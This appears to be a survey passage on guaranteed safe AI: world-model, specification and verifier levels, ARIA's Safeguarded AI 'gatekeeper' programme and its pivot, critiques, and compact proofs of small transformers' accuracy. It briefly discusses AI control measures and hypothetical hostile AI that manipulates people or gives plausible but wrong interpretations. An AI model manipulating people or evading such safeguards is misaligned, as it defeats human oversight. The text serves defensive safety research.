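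1. The specification encodes how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability or a guarantee that holds in the limit.
3. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it errs on the side of caution by allowing for more than can really happen.

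The condition on the world model is the most demanding because it requires the model to include everything relevant, which a proof inside the model can't establish.

A verifier without a world model could check only how a system's outputs relate to its inputs, for example that a robot's speed command never exceeds a limit. Whether a command injures someone depends on where people are and what they do next, so checking a specification about injuries requires a model of both.

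The definition does not restrict how developers build the AI system or require that anyone can interpret it. A verifier might certify the system's whole policy in advance, for every situation in the model, or check each proposed action just before the system takes it. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan of a British research programme, points out that covering every case in advance can take an exponential amount of computation, while a check at run time covers only the current case. If the check fails, a backup controller takes over. It performs the task less well but satisfies the specification in a wider range of situations.

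### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each type would provide if somebody succeeded in building it:

- Level 0: There is no world model, and assumptions about the world stay hidden in the training data and the implementation.
- Level 1: The model is a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: A machine-learned system generates causal models with probabilities. Its developers can test whether it gives enough credence to models that human scientists have proposed.
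- Level 3: Human experts have fully audited the causal model, or the collection of causal models.
- Level 4: Somebody has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: There is no world model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world.

Level 5 ranks highest because no fact about the world can invalidate a guarantee that holds in all worlds. Few useful specifications can reach this level. A program can correctly add two numbers in every possible world, but no robot can keep a crossing clear if workers can move at any speed.

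The sound abstraction at level 4 is a simplified model in which everything the real system can do corresponds to something the model allows. For example, the two-metre limit is sound if everybody in the warehouse walks, but not if somebody rides a scooter.

Engineers already write world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, where they know or control the surroundings. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will always be possible for the world economy, a sensitive ecosystem or human users. For these cases, they suggest that language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program (code with random steps), which experts can read and audit. Alternatively, neural networks could learn a probability distribution over many theories, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on a single one. One system can combine a very strict model of its sensors with a looser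 model of the people around it.

### People as sets of behaviours

An accurate model of a human being would be a form of artificial general intelligence in its own right, as Dalrymple and colleagues observe, and probably nobody could interpret it. They propose to avoid predicting people by using nondeterminism. The world model lists a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. (Infra-Bayesianism is one mathematical theory of such sets.)

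The warehouse model already does this, because it limits how fast a worker can move without forecasting where the worker will go. Suppose an engineer replaces it with a statistical model fitted to last month's recordings, in which only one worker in 1,000 who stood four metres away entered the crossing within three seconds. The robot could then cross more often, at a known risk. But the workers may soon notice that the robot always brakes for them and start stepping out in front of it. The recordings would then be a poor guide to their behaviour, while the two-metre limit would still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues mention the same problem with self-driving cars, where a million safe miles would be weaker evidence of future safety if human drivers became more aggressive around the cars.

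A larger set of behaviours leaves the robot with fewer permitted actions. If workers stand talking five metres from the crossing all morning, the robot delivers nothing until they leave. If the engineer raises the limit to five metres per second to cover scooters, the robot has to wait until the nearest 15 metres are empty, which may never happen. The set has to include what people really do while still leaving the robot something useful to do.

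### Levels of safety specification

Dalrymple and colleagues want a specification that a system could satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by pushing further. By contrast, a learning agent that maximizes a reward for delivered packages can always gain by delivering one more. Specifications can also express things that rewards typically can't, such as comparisons with what would have happened otherwise. One of Dalrymple's examples limits the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

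The levels run from 0 to 7:

- Level 0: There is no specification.
- Level 1: A pool of human judges rates the system's safety by intuition.
- Level 2: A black-box AI interprets a specification in ordinary language.
- Level 3: People write formal specifications by hand for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalize.
- Level 4: The specification is a logical formula, but neural networks connect some of its terms to the physical world.
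- Level 5: AI systems write the parts of the specification, and humans audit every part.
- Level 6: People write formal specifications by hand for comprehensive properties, with substantial effort.
- Level 7: The specification encodes everything humans might want in every context.

The warehouse specification is at level 3 if each worker carries a beacon that transmits coordinates. It is at level 4 if a neural network identifies workers in camera images, and the guarantee then depends on whether the network recognises a worker crouching behind a box.

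A system can satisfy a narrow specification and still cause harm. A robot that topples a shelf onto somebody outside the crossing, for example, still meets the warehouse specification. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions may stop doing so once a system optimizes for it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning.

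Developers could try to learn specifications from data on human choices, but even unlimited data from most sources wouldn't determine what people want. If workers always take the left aisle, they may prefer it or believe that the right one is blocked. Developers could also specify safety for the whole system instead of for each component. Nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, but a formula for "the car stays at least a metre from every pedestrian" is easy to write, given a model of where the pedestrians are.

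### Levels of verifier

| Level | What the verifier does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Runs standardized tests that allow comparison between systems |
| 3 | Generates tests from a template, with randomly chosen details |
| 4 | Uses the system's responses to search for inputs that make it fail |
| 5 | Does the same, but also uses the system's internal states |
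| 6 | Samples in a way that would eventually cover every possible input if it ran forever |
| 7 | Combines level 6 with a search that starts where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | Does the same, and also calculates how much remains uncovered after a finite run |
| 9 | Establishes an upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for humans to read and check |

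Dalrymple and colleagues count levels 8, 9 and 10 as strong. Level 8 replaces level 7's asymptotic guarantee with a numerical one. Suppose a level 7 verifier has run for a week without finding a failure. It would eventually cover every case, but nobody knows whether it has covered 9% or 99% of them so far. A level 8 verifier might show that the cases it hasn't covered make up 0.1% of those the system will meet in use, so the failure rate is at most 0.1%.

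Level 9 is enough for a formal proof, because a person doesn't have to follow a proof of ten million steps if a program they trust checks each step. Such a checker can be as short as a few hundred lines of code. Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes highly specialized labour, and they hope that AI theorem provers will take over most of this work.

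A level 9 verifier is still a poor safeguard if the world model is poor, because the verifier levels measure only how firmly the conclusion follows from that model. A level 1 world model is a black-box simulator, which can be wrong about everything that matters.

### Proofs down to the hardware

Hackers have broken into formally verified systems by attacking physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had assumed. To address this problem, Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose provably compliant systems, which Dalrymple and colleagues include in the guaranteed safe family. The plan starts with simple devices such as sensors, memory and processors. Each would come with a proof, based on physics, that it meets its specification, and with a protocol guaranteed to reveal failure or tampering. Engineers would then combine these devices into larger systems, whose proofs would use the proofs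 for their parts.

Some of the proposed devices have modest specifications, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. AI chips might work only in a permitted place or for a limited time, or include a remote off-switch. A sensor would erase its cryptographic keys if someone tampered with it. Tegmark and Omohundro would also replace neural networks with ordinary, verifiable code where possible, by having AI write the code or extracting the algorithm that a network has learned.

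### How long a certificate lasts

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the effect of errors in the world model. Suppose a proof establishes that a policy satisfies the specification for n steps relative to the model, and that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The policy then satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

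For ε = 10⁻⁶, this is about 0.99 after 10,000 steps and 0.37 after a million. At one step per second, 10,000 steps take about three hours and a million take about 12 days. To stay at 0.99 for a million steps, ε has to be about 10⁻⁸. By the 3/n rule for clean tests, observations would have to cover 300 million steps without a model error to support that figure, which would take more than nine years at that rate.

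The formula also requires ε to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that no error has happened so far*. If ε limits only the overall chance of an error at each step, the probability of no errors in n steps is guaranteed to be at least 1 − nε. This lower bound is again 0.99 for 10,000 steps, but it is zero for a million.

Both results are lower bounds, and the system may be safer than they indicate, because many errors in a model do no harm. For example, a worker who moves at three metres per second on the far side of the building proves the model wrong but endangers nobody.

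But planning can also make errors in the model much more harmful. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot picks a rarely visited shortcut because its world model predicts that the shortcut is fast and safe, but forklifts drive there, and none appeared in the model's training data. Suppose the model is wrong about ten routes out of 10,000 and, because it omits their traffic, predicts that these ten are the fastest. Its error rate on a random route is 0.1%, but a planner that picks the fastest predicted route will choose one of the ten every time. A value of ε measured during ordinary operation can therefore be far too low for the plans a capable system selects.

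Delgrange proposes that agents keep measuring the reliability of their world models while they learn. A verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about it. For changes of policy, the agent would keep every model that is consistent with its data and accept a change only if it is an improvement under all of them. In unfamiliar surroundings the agent would go through a loop:

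1. A language model proposes a specification, or breaks the task into smaller ones.
2. It writes a program that serves as a world model of the new surroundings.
3. A verifier checks the program against the specification and reports counterexamples.
4. The language model revises the program or the tasks.
5. The agent acts, collects more observations and starts again.

This is a research agenda and not a working system. According to Delgrange, existing methods for verification during training either need an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, need complete knowledge of the environment's dynamics, or fail to scale to large problems.

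### Can anyone model the world well enough?

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, names Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds as the two most substantive critiques.

Part of the dispute is about what the proponents claim. Dickson describes them as believing that proofs can effectively guarantee a failure rate of 0% for complex AI systems in the physical world. Martinez Suñe replies that the specification may contain probabilities, so the approach doesn't require a failure rate of zero. The definition shows that this is correct, but it helps the proponents little, because a claim that harm has a probability below one in a million depends on the world model just as much as a claim that harm is impossible.

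The more serious objection is that the world is too complex to model, and critics most often cite biology. For automated medical research, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a specification that limits how harmful a proposed molecule can be. To check this, a verifier would need a model that predicts what a new molecule does inside a human body. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds estimates that proofs of this kind require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", and notes that the function of much human RNA is unknown. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single cell with a deliberately minimal genome. A human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells.

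How damaging this is depends on the specification. A DNA synthesizer that refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens only has to compare strings, so proving that it works is feasible. Refusing every *harmful* sequence would require biological knowledge that we don't have. Tegmark and Omohundro's example of a machine that can't make "certain pathogens" is the easy case, but an AI that designs new pathogens creates the hard case.

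Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. First, world models can include their own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when knowledge is poor. Second, every safety strategy depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. Third, the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, so if AI can be that dangerous, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible.

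The last reply overlooks that an attacker needs to understand only one route to its goal, while the verifier's model has to cover every route. The AI's knowledge might also exist only as opaque weights, and a world model made from those would be the black-box simulator at level 1. The point about explicit assumptions is a sound reason to write assumptions down, but it gives no reason to think they are true.

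Human minds may be harder to model than human bodies. A commenter quotes a passage from *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* which says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly, because they could model and exploit human psychology. The commenter asks how anyone would construct a sound overapproximation of that psychology, meaning a set that includes every way a person might react.

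A maximum speed is enough to limit where a person might walk, but no comparable limit exists for what a person might do after reading a message. If the world model includes every possible reaction, some will be disastrous and the verifier can't approve any message. If it includes fewer, it may omit a reaction that a manipulative system can provoke. Restricting the AI to outputs such as power grid settings avoids this problem but gives up much of what people now use AI for.

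Even with perfect laws of physics, a verifier would lack the data to apply them. Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on the state of human cells, which nobody can deduce from physics alone. They propose to infer such facts from observation and allow cautiously for what remains unknown. This works when measurements are good, but poor measurements leave so many possibilities to allow for that the verifier could approve almost no action.

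The remaining objection is that harm is hard to define formally. People disagree about borderline cases, and whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on almost anything. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that most approaches to AI safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help by criticizing proposed specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree. But a gap in the specification is a bigger problem for an approach that promises a guarantee, because the guarantee covers only the harms that someone defined in advance, while a developer who relies on tests and monitoring has some chance of noticing others.

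Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful sound approximations are feasible "risible", and adds that monitoring for anomalies would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That goes too far, because the guarantee holds relative to a model, and a careful operator should monitor whether the model still fits. An alarm that sounds when something in the warehouse moves faster than two metres per second is one way to do this. The critics' arguments are strong for open-ended tasks that involve biology or persuasion, but much weaker for closed settings with good measurements.

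### The Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put the approach into practice through its £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme. In the founding plan, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI meant to understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The work had three parts. One group of teams would build a language and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A single institution would adapt frontier AI models to write world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. The remaining teams would apply the results to tasks such as balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains and optimizing clinical trials.

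The plan aimed for levels 2 to 4 on the world-model scale and levels 7 to 9 on the verifier scale, so its lowest target was one level below what Dalrymple and colleagues count as strong. By the end, at least one narrow demonstration was meant to outperform existing operations in a field where full use would be worth billions of pounds. Dalrymple also wanted to give competing developers a reason to agree on a slower path. They might find it rational to do so if AI with quantitative guarantees could make the world safe from rogue AI in under 15 years and earn more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way.

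Dalrymple's criteria for early applications exclude the critics' best examples. A suitable field has a solid scientific consensus, isn't very hard to measure, and can be predicted despite small differences in starting conditions. Electricity grids meet these criteria far better than the human immune system does. The criteria were sensible for a first demonstration, but success would have given little evidence about whether the method extends to the fields where the critics expect it to fail.

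In April 2025, nine teams were starting on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford project aimed to verify AI in business processes with PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models. Another dealt with coordinating electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British grid. Grid operators had avoided using multi-agent reinforcement learning for this because it lacked safety guarantees. The project's first tasks included writing rigorous safety specifications.

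In November 2025, ARIA was about to choose an institution for the machine-learning part of the programme, but it stopped the selection and kept the money for the software tools. The £18 million award had been scheduled to run from early 2026 to the end of 2027. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon acquire the needed abilities without a dedicated team.

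ARIA later dropped the planned second phase of applications to physical systems such as grids, although the first-phase projects continue to their scheduled end. ARIA had originally hoped to show that a gatekeeper is a much safer way to offer powerful AI than a general-purpose chat interface. It concluded from rapid progress that developers would not keep high-risk AI from open release. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical advisor.

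Ammann adds in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now has two parts, tools and applications, and its applications start with cybersecurity. The programme aims to have large numbers of AI agents produce software together with proofs that the software is correct. HACMS, a US military research programme, set a precedent by using formally verified components, including a small operating-system core called seL4. These components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. Such proofs have taken more and more effort as systems grow, and ARIA is betting that AI can change that.

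ARIA doesn't list the world's being too complex to model among its reasons for changing the plan, but the new plan moves towards problems where that objection is weakest. The original certificate was to cover what an AI controller does to a power grid, so it needed a model of the grid and its users. A certificate for code needs a model of how the computer executes the code and what an attacker can do. If the proof passes the checker, the guarantee doesn't depend on which AI wrote the code or why.

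The certificate also covers less, since a proof that a firewall is correct doesn't limit what the AI that wrote it does elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds broadly likes the idea of using AI to develop verified software but argues that it can't replace work on AI safety, partly because developing such software instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Verified software can still reduce the damage a hostile AI could do, because it has fewer flaws to exploit. Ammann similarly describes the goal as making society more resilient.

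In September 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme opened a rolling call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate group will attack each verified system. The programme ends in late 2027, and its revised plan leaves open how much AI can help with proofs if future models turn out to be less reliable or harder to steer. Proof checkers can catch a false proof, but people still have to audit the specifications and assumptions, and Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on those.

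## Compact proofs about trained networks

A compact proof works from a neural network's weights and avoids checking every input. A guaranteed safe AI certificate, by contrast, can treat the network as a black box, because the safeguard is outside the network. A compact proof needs no assumptions about how training produced the weights, so it applies to networks that no regret bound covers.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on networks small enough to check completely. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's learned algorithm from its weights. Most earlier formal verification of neural networks dealt with local robustness, meaning that small changes to a particular input don't change the output. Gross and colleagues wanted theorems about a network's performance over all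 its inputs.

### The theorem and the two parts of its proof

Let M be a trained network and D a probability distribution over pairs of an input x and its correct answer l. Let f be a score that compares the network's output with the correct answer. Every theorem has the form

E[ f(l, M(x)) ] ≥ b,

where E is the average over pairs drawn from D. The score can be anything with a formal definition. Gross and colleagues use accuracy, which scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they make all inputs equally likely. A bound of b = 0.95 then means that the network is wrong on at most 5% of inputs. This is an average-case conclusion, but unlike the result of a random test it has no chance of being wrong if the proof is valid.

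The proof consists of a computation and a general argument. The computation takes a network's weights and produces a number. The general argument shows that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true average score. Running the computation on the actual weights gives the lower bound b.

In a brute-force proof, the computation runs the network on every input and counts the right answers, and the general argument is trivial. At the other extreme, a computation that always returns 0 is very short but proves only that accuracy is at least 0%.

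A list of the network's weights would itself be much longer than any reasonable general argument, so Gross and colleagues count only the computation as the proof's length. If a developer retrains the network, the general argument still holds and the developer only has to rerun the computation. The resulting bound may be useless if the network has learned a different algorithm, but it will still be valid.

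A proof's length measures how much work it takes to check, which can be much less than the work of finding it. Some of the shortest proofs in the experiment rely on a table of hints, and the simplest way to compute this table takes longer than the brute-force proof. A compact proof can therefore save a lot of work for a regulator who checks it without saving any for the developer who has to find it.

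### A network that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers. Each takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to run them all, so the researchers could compare each bound with the true accuracy. They trained each network on 384,000 random inputs, about 2.3% of the total. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all inputs.

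These transformers have a single layer with only an attention mechanism, which gives the four numbers weights that add up to 1. Each number contributes points to the 64 possible answers in proportion to its weight, and the network outputs the answer with the most points.

The researchers found a simple algorithm by examining the weights of one network, then confirmed it for all 151 networks using summary statistics. The network attends more to larger numbers, with attention growing by a factor of about 3.4 each time a number increases by 1. It then copies the number it attends to, because attending to a number raises that number's output score by about 22 points more than the scores of other numbers, on average.

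Suppose the input is 10, 57, 3, 56. The number 57 gets about 77% of the attention, 56 gets about 23%, and 10 and 3 get almost none. The score for 57 is therefore about 0.77 × 22 − 0.23 × 22 ≈ 12 points higher than the score for 56, and the network outputs 57.

The copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 inputs consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. The order of the numbers has a weak effect on attention, and the last number has a weak effect through a direct path that bypasses attention and adds a few points. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of order on attention, average accuracy changed only from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

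### From brute force to shorter proofs

The experiment covered 102 proof strategies. One is brute force, one is the "cubic" proof, and the other 100 are variants of a "sub-cubic" proof. Each variant combines one of ten ways of bounding errors in attention, one of five ways of handling the direct path, and one of two ways of adding up the parts.

Brute force requires no understanding of the network. It takes about 2⁴⁷ operations, or 141 trillion, and gives the exact accuracy.

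The cubic proof requires a little understanding. Gross told the podcast host Filan, in *40*, an interview from early 2025, that this step needs only one insight: the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number, so everything else can count as error. The proof works like this:

1. Sort the inputs into groups by their largest number, their last number, and how many of the other positions hold something smaller than the largest. One group contains the inputs whose largest number is 57, whose last number is 33, and which have two more numbers below 57.
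2. For each smaller number, fill both of those positions with it and check that the network would still answer 57, whatever the order. For example, check 57, 12, 12, 33 and then 57, 40, 40, 33.
3. If 12 and 40 both pass, conclude that the network is also right when one position holds 12 and the other 40. Attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture can't mislead the network more than the worse of the two numbers does alone.
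4. Count all the inputs made up of numbers that passed, and treat every other input in the group as wrong.

If 50 of the 57 smaller numbers pass in this group, the proof certifies 3 × 50² = 7,500 of the group's 3 × 57² = 9,747 inputs. (The factor of 3 counts the three positions 57 can occupy.) The seven failures leave 23% of the group uncertified, even if the network is right on all of it.

The whole proof needs about 179,000 such checks instead of 16.8 million runs. Each check also takes little computation, because the proof computes the main tables of attention and points once and reuses them. The total is about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations, and the average bound is 0.953.

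The cubic proof is named for how its length grows with the range of numbers. If the numbers ran from 0 to 127 instead of 0 to 63, the cubic proof would be about eight times as long and the brute-force proof about 32 times as long.

A sub-cubic proof has to be even shorter, so it can't examine every combination of largest number, last number and one other number. It considers two of these at a time and assumes the worst case for the third. This step relies on the fact that attention depends on a number's size.

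In the network the researchers examined most closely, the largest number typically puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead of any other. The most misleading smaller number can raise a wrong answer by around 43 points. If the largest number is 57 and the proof has to allow for a misleading 56, adjusting for attention reduces the 43 points to about 13, which is still more than 7, so the proof can't certify the input. If the next number is at most 54, the 43 points shrink to about 1, too little to change the answer. The proof therefore certifies inputs in which the largest number exceeds the next by a large enough gap, usually between 1 and 5, and treats the rest as wrong.

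Assuming the worst about each part separately can also combine cases that never occur together. Suppose the last number adds 10 points to one part of a calculation and takes 10 points from another, or the reverse. The sum is always zero, but adding the two worst cases gives −20. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of the shared number from one part into the other before looking for the worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

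| Proof | Operations | Average bound on accuracy | Errors the bound permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 13,000 |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | 787,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 5.0 million |
| Sub-cubic, with the cheapest treatment of attention and the direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 | 12.0 million |

### What a 95% bound leaves open

On average, the networks get about 13,000 inputs wrong. The cubic proof shows only that they get at most 787,000 wrong, a bound about 60 times the actual number, but it takes four million times fewer operations than brute force.

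For anyone who only wants to know the average accuracy of one of these networks, a random test is much better than the cubic proof. A typical network would get about eight of 10,000 random inputs wrong, so the tester could conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.15%. The cubic proof only guarantees that it is at most 4.7%.

Unlike random testing, the proof certifies some groups of inputs completely. A tester who draws 10,000 inputs at random can't rule out a single bad input among the other 16.8 million, but the proof shows that the certified groups contain none. If one wrong answer would be a disaster, an operator could restrict the network to those groups. The operator would still have no assurance for 4.7% of inputs.

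The proof handles each group separately, so it also works for other distributions over the same inputs. Only the weight of each group changes, but Gross and colleagues note that this may make the bound much worse. For example, if the two largest numbers always differed by 1, a sub-cubic proof might certify almost nothing.

Compactness matters more for larger inputs. The researchers reused their strategies on hundreds of networks that pick the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The cubic bounds were 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% respectively, and the proofs took less than two minutes. For 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3. That makes brute force impractical, though a random test would still give a tighter limit on the average than the compact proof does.

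The formal evidence has two gaps. Gross and colleagues wrote the general arguments on paper, so a computer hasn't checked them. The arguments also assume exact real numbers, while computers round. The researchers expect that existing methods can bound the effect of rounding, but left this for later work.

### Worst values for unexplained parts

Interpretability researchers usually test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant. They might set those parts to zero, to their average values or to values from other inputs. If the network still performs well, this supports the explanation. Deleting the effect of order on attention was a test of this kind.

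A proof can't replace the unexplained part of a network with zeros or averages, because the real values may be different. For example, if they were sometimes larger than average, a proof that assumed the average could reach a false conclusion. The proof must either calculate the unexplained part exactly, which makes the proof longer, or assume the value that would hurt performance most. Gross and colleagues call the second option "pessimal ablation".

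The worst case can be much larger than the typical case. If 10,000 numbers are each 0.01 or −0.01, with random signs, their sum will usually be about 1 in magnitude. Someone who knows only that no number exceeds 0.01 in magnitude has to allow for a sum as large as 100.

This problem shows up in the attention mechanism. The network calculates attention by multiplying four matrices (tables of weights). Their product is very close to a simple pattern in which attention depends only on a number's size. This pattern has a strength of about 7,800 on a standard measure, while the next strongest has a strength of 13. An explanation that mentions only size therefore describes the product very well.

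Multiplying the four matrices together would show exactly how far the product departs from the pattern, but that takes too much computation for the shortest proofs. They must instead remove the simple patterns from each matrix and bound the effect of what is left, which looks like random noise.

In the network that the researchers examined most closely, the leftovers change the difference between any two numbers' attention scores by at most 1.85. The score rises by about 7 each time a number increases by 1. The true error is therefore at most about a quarter of that rise, too small to give 56 a higher score than 57.

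The leftover matrices can stretch a list of numbers by factors of at most about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. If each matrix's output pointed in exactly the direction that the next one stretches most, these factors would multiply, and the error could reach 43. That equals about six steps, so a proof using this bound has to allow for the network attending to 51 as much as to 57. Bounding the factors with even less computation gives 2,732, or about 390 steps, which is far more than the 63 steps in the whole range from 0 to 63, so the resulting bound on accuracy would be empty.

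Gross and colleagues found better methods. The best limits the error to 5.7, less than one step, but still requires multiplying some of the matrices. A method that uses each weight only about once limits it to 97, or 14 steps, and methods of this type produce the bound of 0.283 in the last row of the table.

Gross and colleagues call small leftovers that no known explanation covers "structureless noise" or "structureless error". They suspect that there is often no short reason why these errors don't build up. In a deeper network, a proof would have to carry the worst-case error from one layer into the next and assume the worst case again there.

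The leftovers in this network aren't purely random, though. When the researchers replaced them with random numbers of the same typical size, the error averaged 1.31 instead of 1.85, a difference of about four standard deviations. The researchers suggest this is because errors mattered less in training for large numbers, which tend to lead by a wider gap. A proof that used this pattern might do a little better.

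In the interview with Filan, Gross compares the problem to explaining how a person grows. A full explanation would have to describe how growth works and also establish that nothing in the body acts like the poisons that can stop growth in tiny doses. Interpretability researchers spend most of their time on how a network produces its behavior and very little on showing that nothing else in the network disrupts it.

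One remedy is to train the network further so that the noise shrinks, and Gross was advising projects that tried this in early 2025. Some noise can't go to zero, however, because the same weights are useful for other inputs. Gross and colleagues also suggest using typical values instead of worst-case ones, as heuristic explanations do.

### Modular addition, groups and language models

In later work, Chun Hei Yip, Gross and two co-authors applied compact proofs to a network trained on modular addition, where numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. The network contains a multilayer perceptron, a type of layer found in large language models but not in the largest-of-four networks. These layers are nonlinear, so the combined effect of two inputs isn't always the sum of their separate effects. Gross considers them the hardest part of a network to compress.

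According to Gross, the network represents numbers as positions on a circle, and the layer approximates the area under a curve by adding up boxes, one per neuron. Turning the circle shifts the curve without changing the area under it, so one argument covers every possible answer. The main thing left to prove is that a certain area is positive.

The length of this part of the proof is roughly the number of weights plus the number of inputs, whereas the length by brute force is roughly their product. For a layer with 10,000 weights and 10,000 inputs, that would be about 20,000 steps instead of 100 million. The resulting bounds are loose. Some boxes overestimate the area and others underestimate it, and the errors mostly cancel, but nobody understands why, so the proof can't use the cancellation.

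Wilson Wu, Gross and two co-authors extended the approach to group operations. A group is a set of moves, such as the rotations of a cube, in which doing one move after another always has the same result as a single move from the set. The proof starts with an idealized network and uses symmetry to show that its answer is always right, and by what margin. It then bounds the difference between the idealized weights and the real ones. If the difference is smaller than the margin, the real network is right too.

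Gross says that the idealized part adds very little to the proof's length, nearly all of which goes into bounding the difference. The same techniques for bounding it worked in all three tasks. This is encouraging, since researchers may not have to invent new ones for every network, but it also means that structureless error wasn't limited to the first experiment.

In early 2025, Gross was also advising a project that applied crosscoders to small language models. Crosscoders are auxiliary networks that describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. A proof would first calculate how well the model would do if this description were exact. It would then bound the error in the description and how much the features affect each other.

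Checking every pair of features takes roughly as many model runs as the square of the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is 100 million runs, so the method saves computation only if the dataset has more than 100 million inputs. Gross acknowledged to Filan that it might take at least as much computation as brute force, and he thought the bounds would almost certainly be vacuous. The practical aim was to find which interactions between features would add the most error to a proof, and therefore what the crosscoder leaves out.

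### Proofs as a test of understanding

Gross originally wanted proofs about neural networks, but came to value them more as a measure of how good an interpretation is. A shorter proof indicates that the interpretation compresses the network's behaviour more, and a tighter bound indicates that the interpretation is more faithful.

Other measures are easier to game. In causal scrubbing, a form of ablation, researchers randomize whatever is irrelevant according to an explanation and check whether the behaviour survives. Gross points out that "the whole network" would get a perfect score as an explanation, because it leaves nothing to randomize. "The network computes the maximum" is short and nearly true, but it doesn't explain how. Neither would do well as a compact proof, because the first leads to the brute-force proof and the second is the statement that needs proving.

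This would matter most if AI systems took over interpreting other AI systems. An explanation written to please human readers could be plausible but wrong, whereas a computer could check a proof and measure its length.

The experiment partly supports this use of proofs. Gross and colleagues counted how many free parameters each proof leaves to computation. Brute force leaves about a billion, the cubic proof about 16,000, and some sub-cubic proofs about 4,000, so shorter proofs do tend to rely on more understanding. For a given type of sub-cubic proof, bounds also tend to be tighter for networks whose attention is closer to the idealized pattern. In the clearest case, closeness to that pattern accounts for about 41% of the variation in tightness.

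But the two parts of the measure conflict. Across all the strategies, proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds, since they also leave out more detail, so comparing interpretations by their bounds only makes sense if the proofs are about equally long. An interpretation can also be correct in every important respect and still get a bad bound because controlling the noise takes a lot of computation. In the largest-of-four networks, the size explanation is almost perfect, yet the shortest proofs based on it certify less than a third of the inputs. A bad bound may therefore reflect a bad interpretation or just a lack of good techniques for bounding noise.

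Gross answers that difficulty in shortening a proof has repeatedly revealed something nobody understood, such as the cancelling errors in modular addition. Proofs therefore help researchers decide what to study next, even when the bounds are too weak to rely on. The original experiment gives only modest support for this view, since its proofs, as Gross and colleagues concede, led to no qualitatively new insights.

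Gross also argues that proving even a narrow property can rule out a wide range of failures. A proof that a web browser never prints a document unless the user clicks "print" would also prove that attackers can't run arbitrary code in it, because such code could print a document. Similarly, Gross suggests proving that a second AI model would judge a network's outputs safe on a very broad set of inputs. The second model's judgement would be a crude stand-in for safety, but a short enough proof might reveal *why* the outputs look safe, and people could then judge whether that reason is good.

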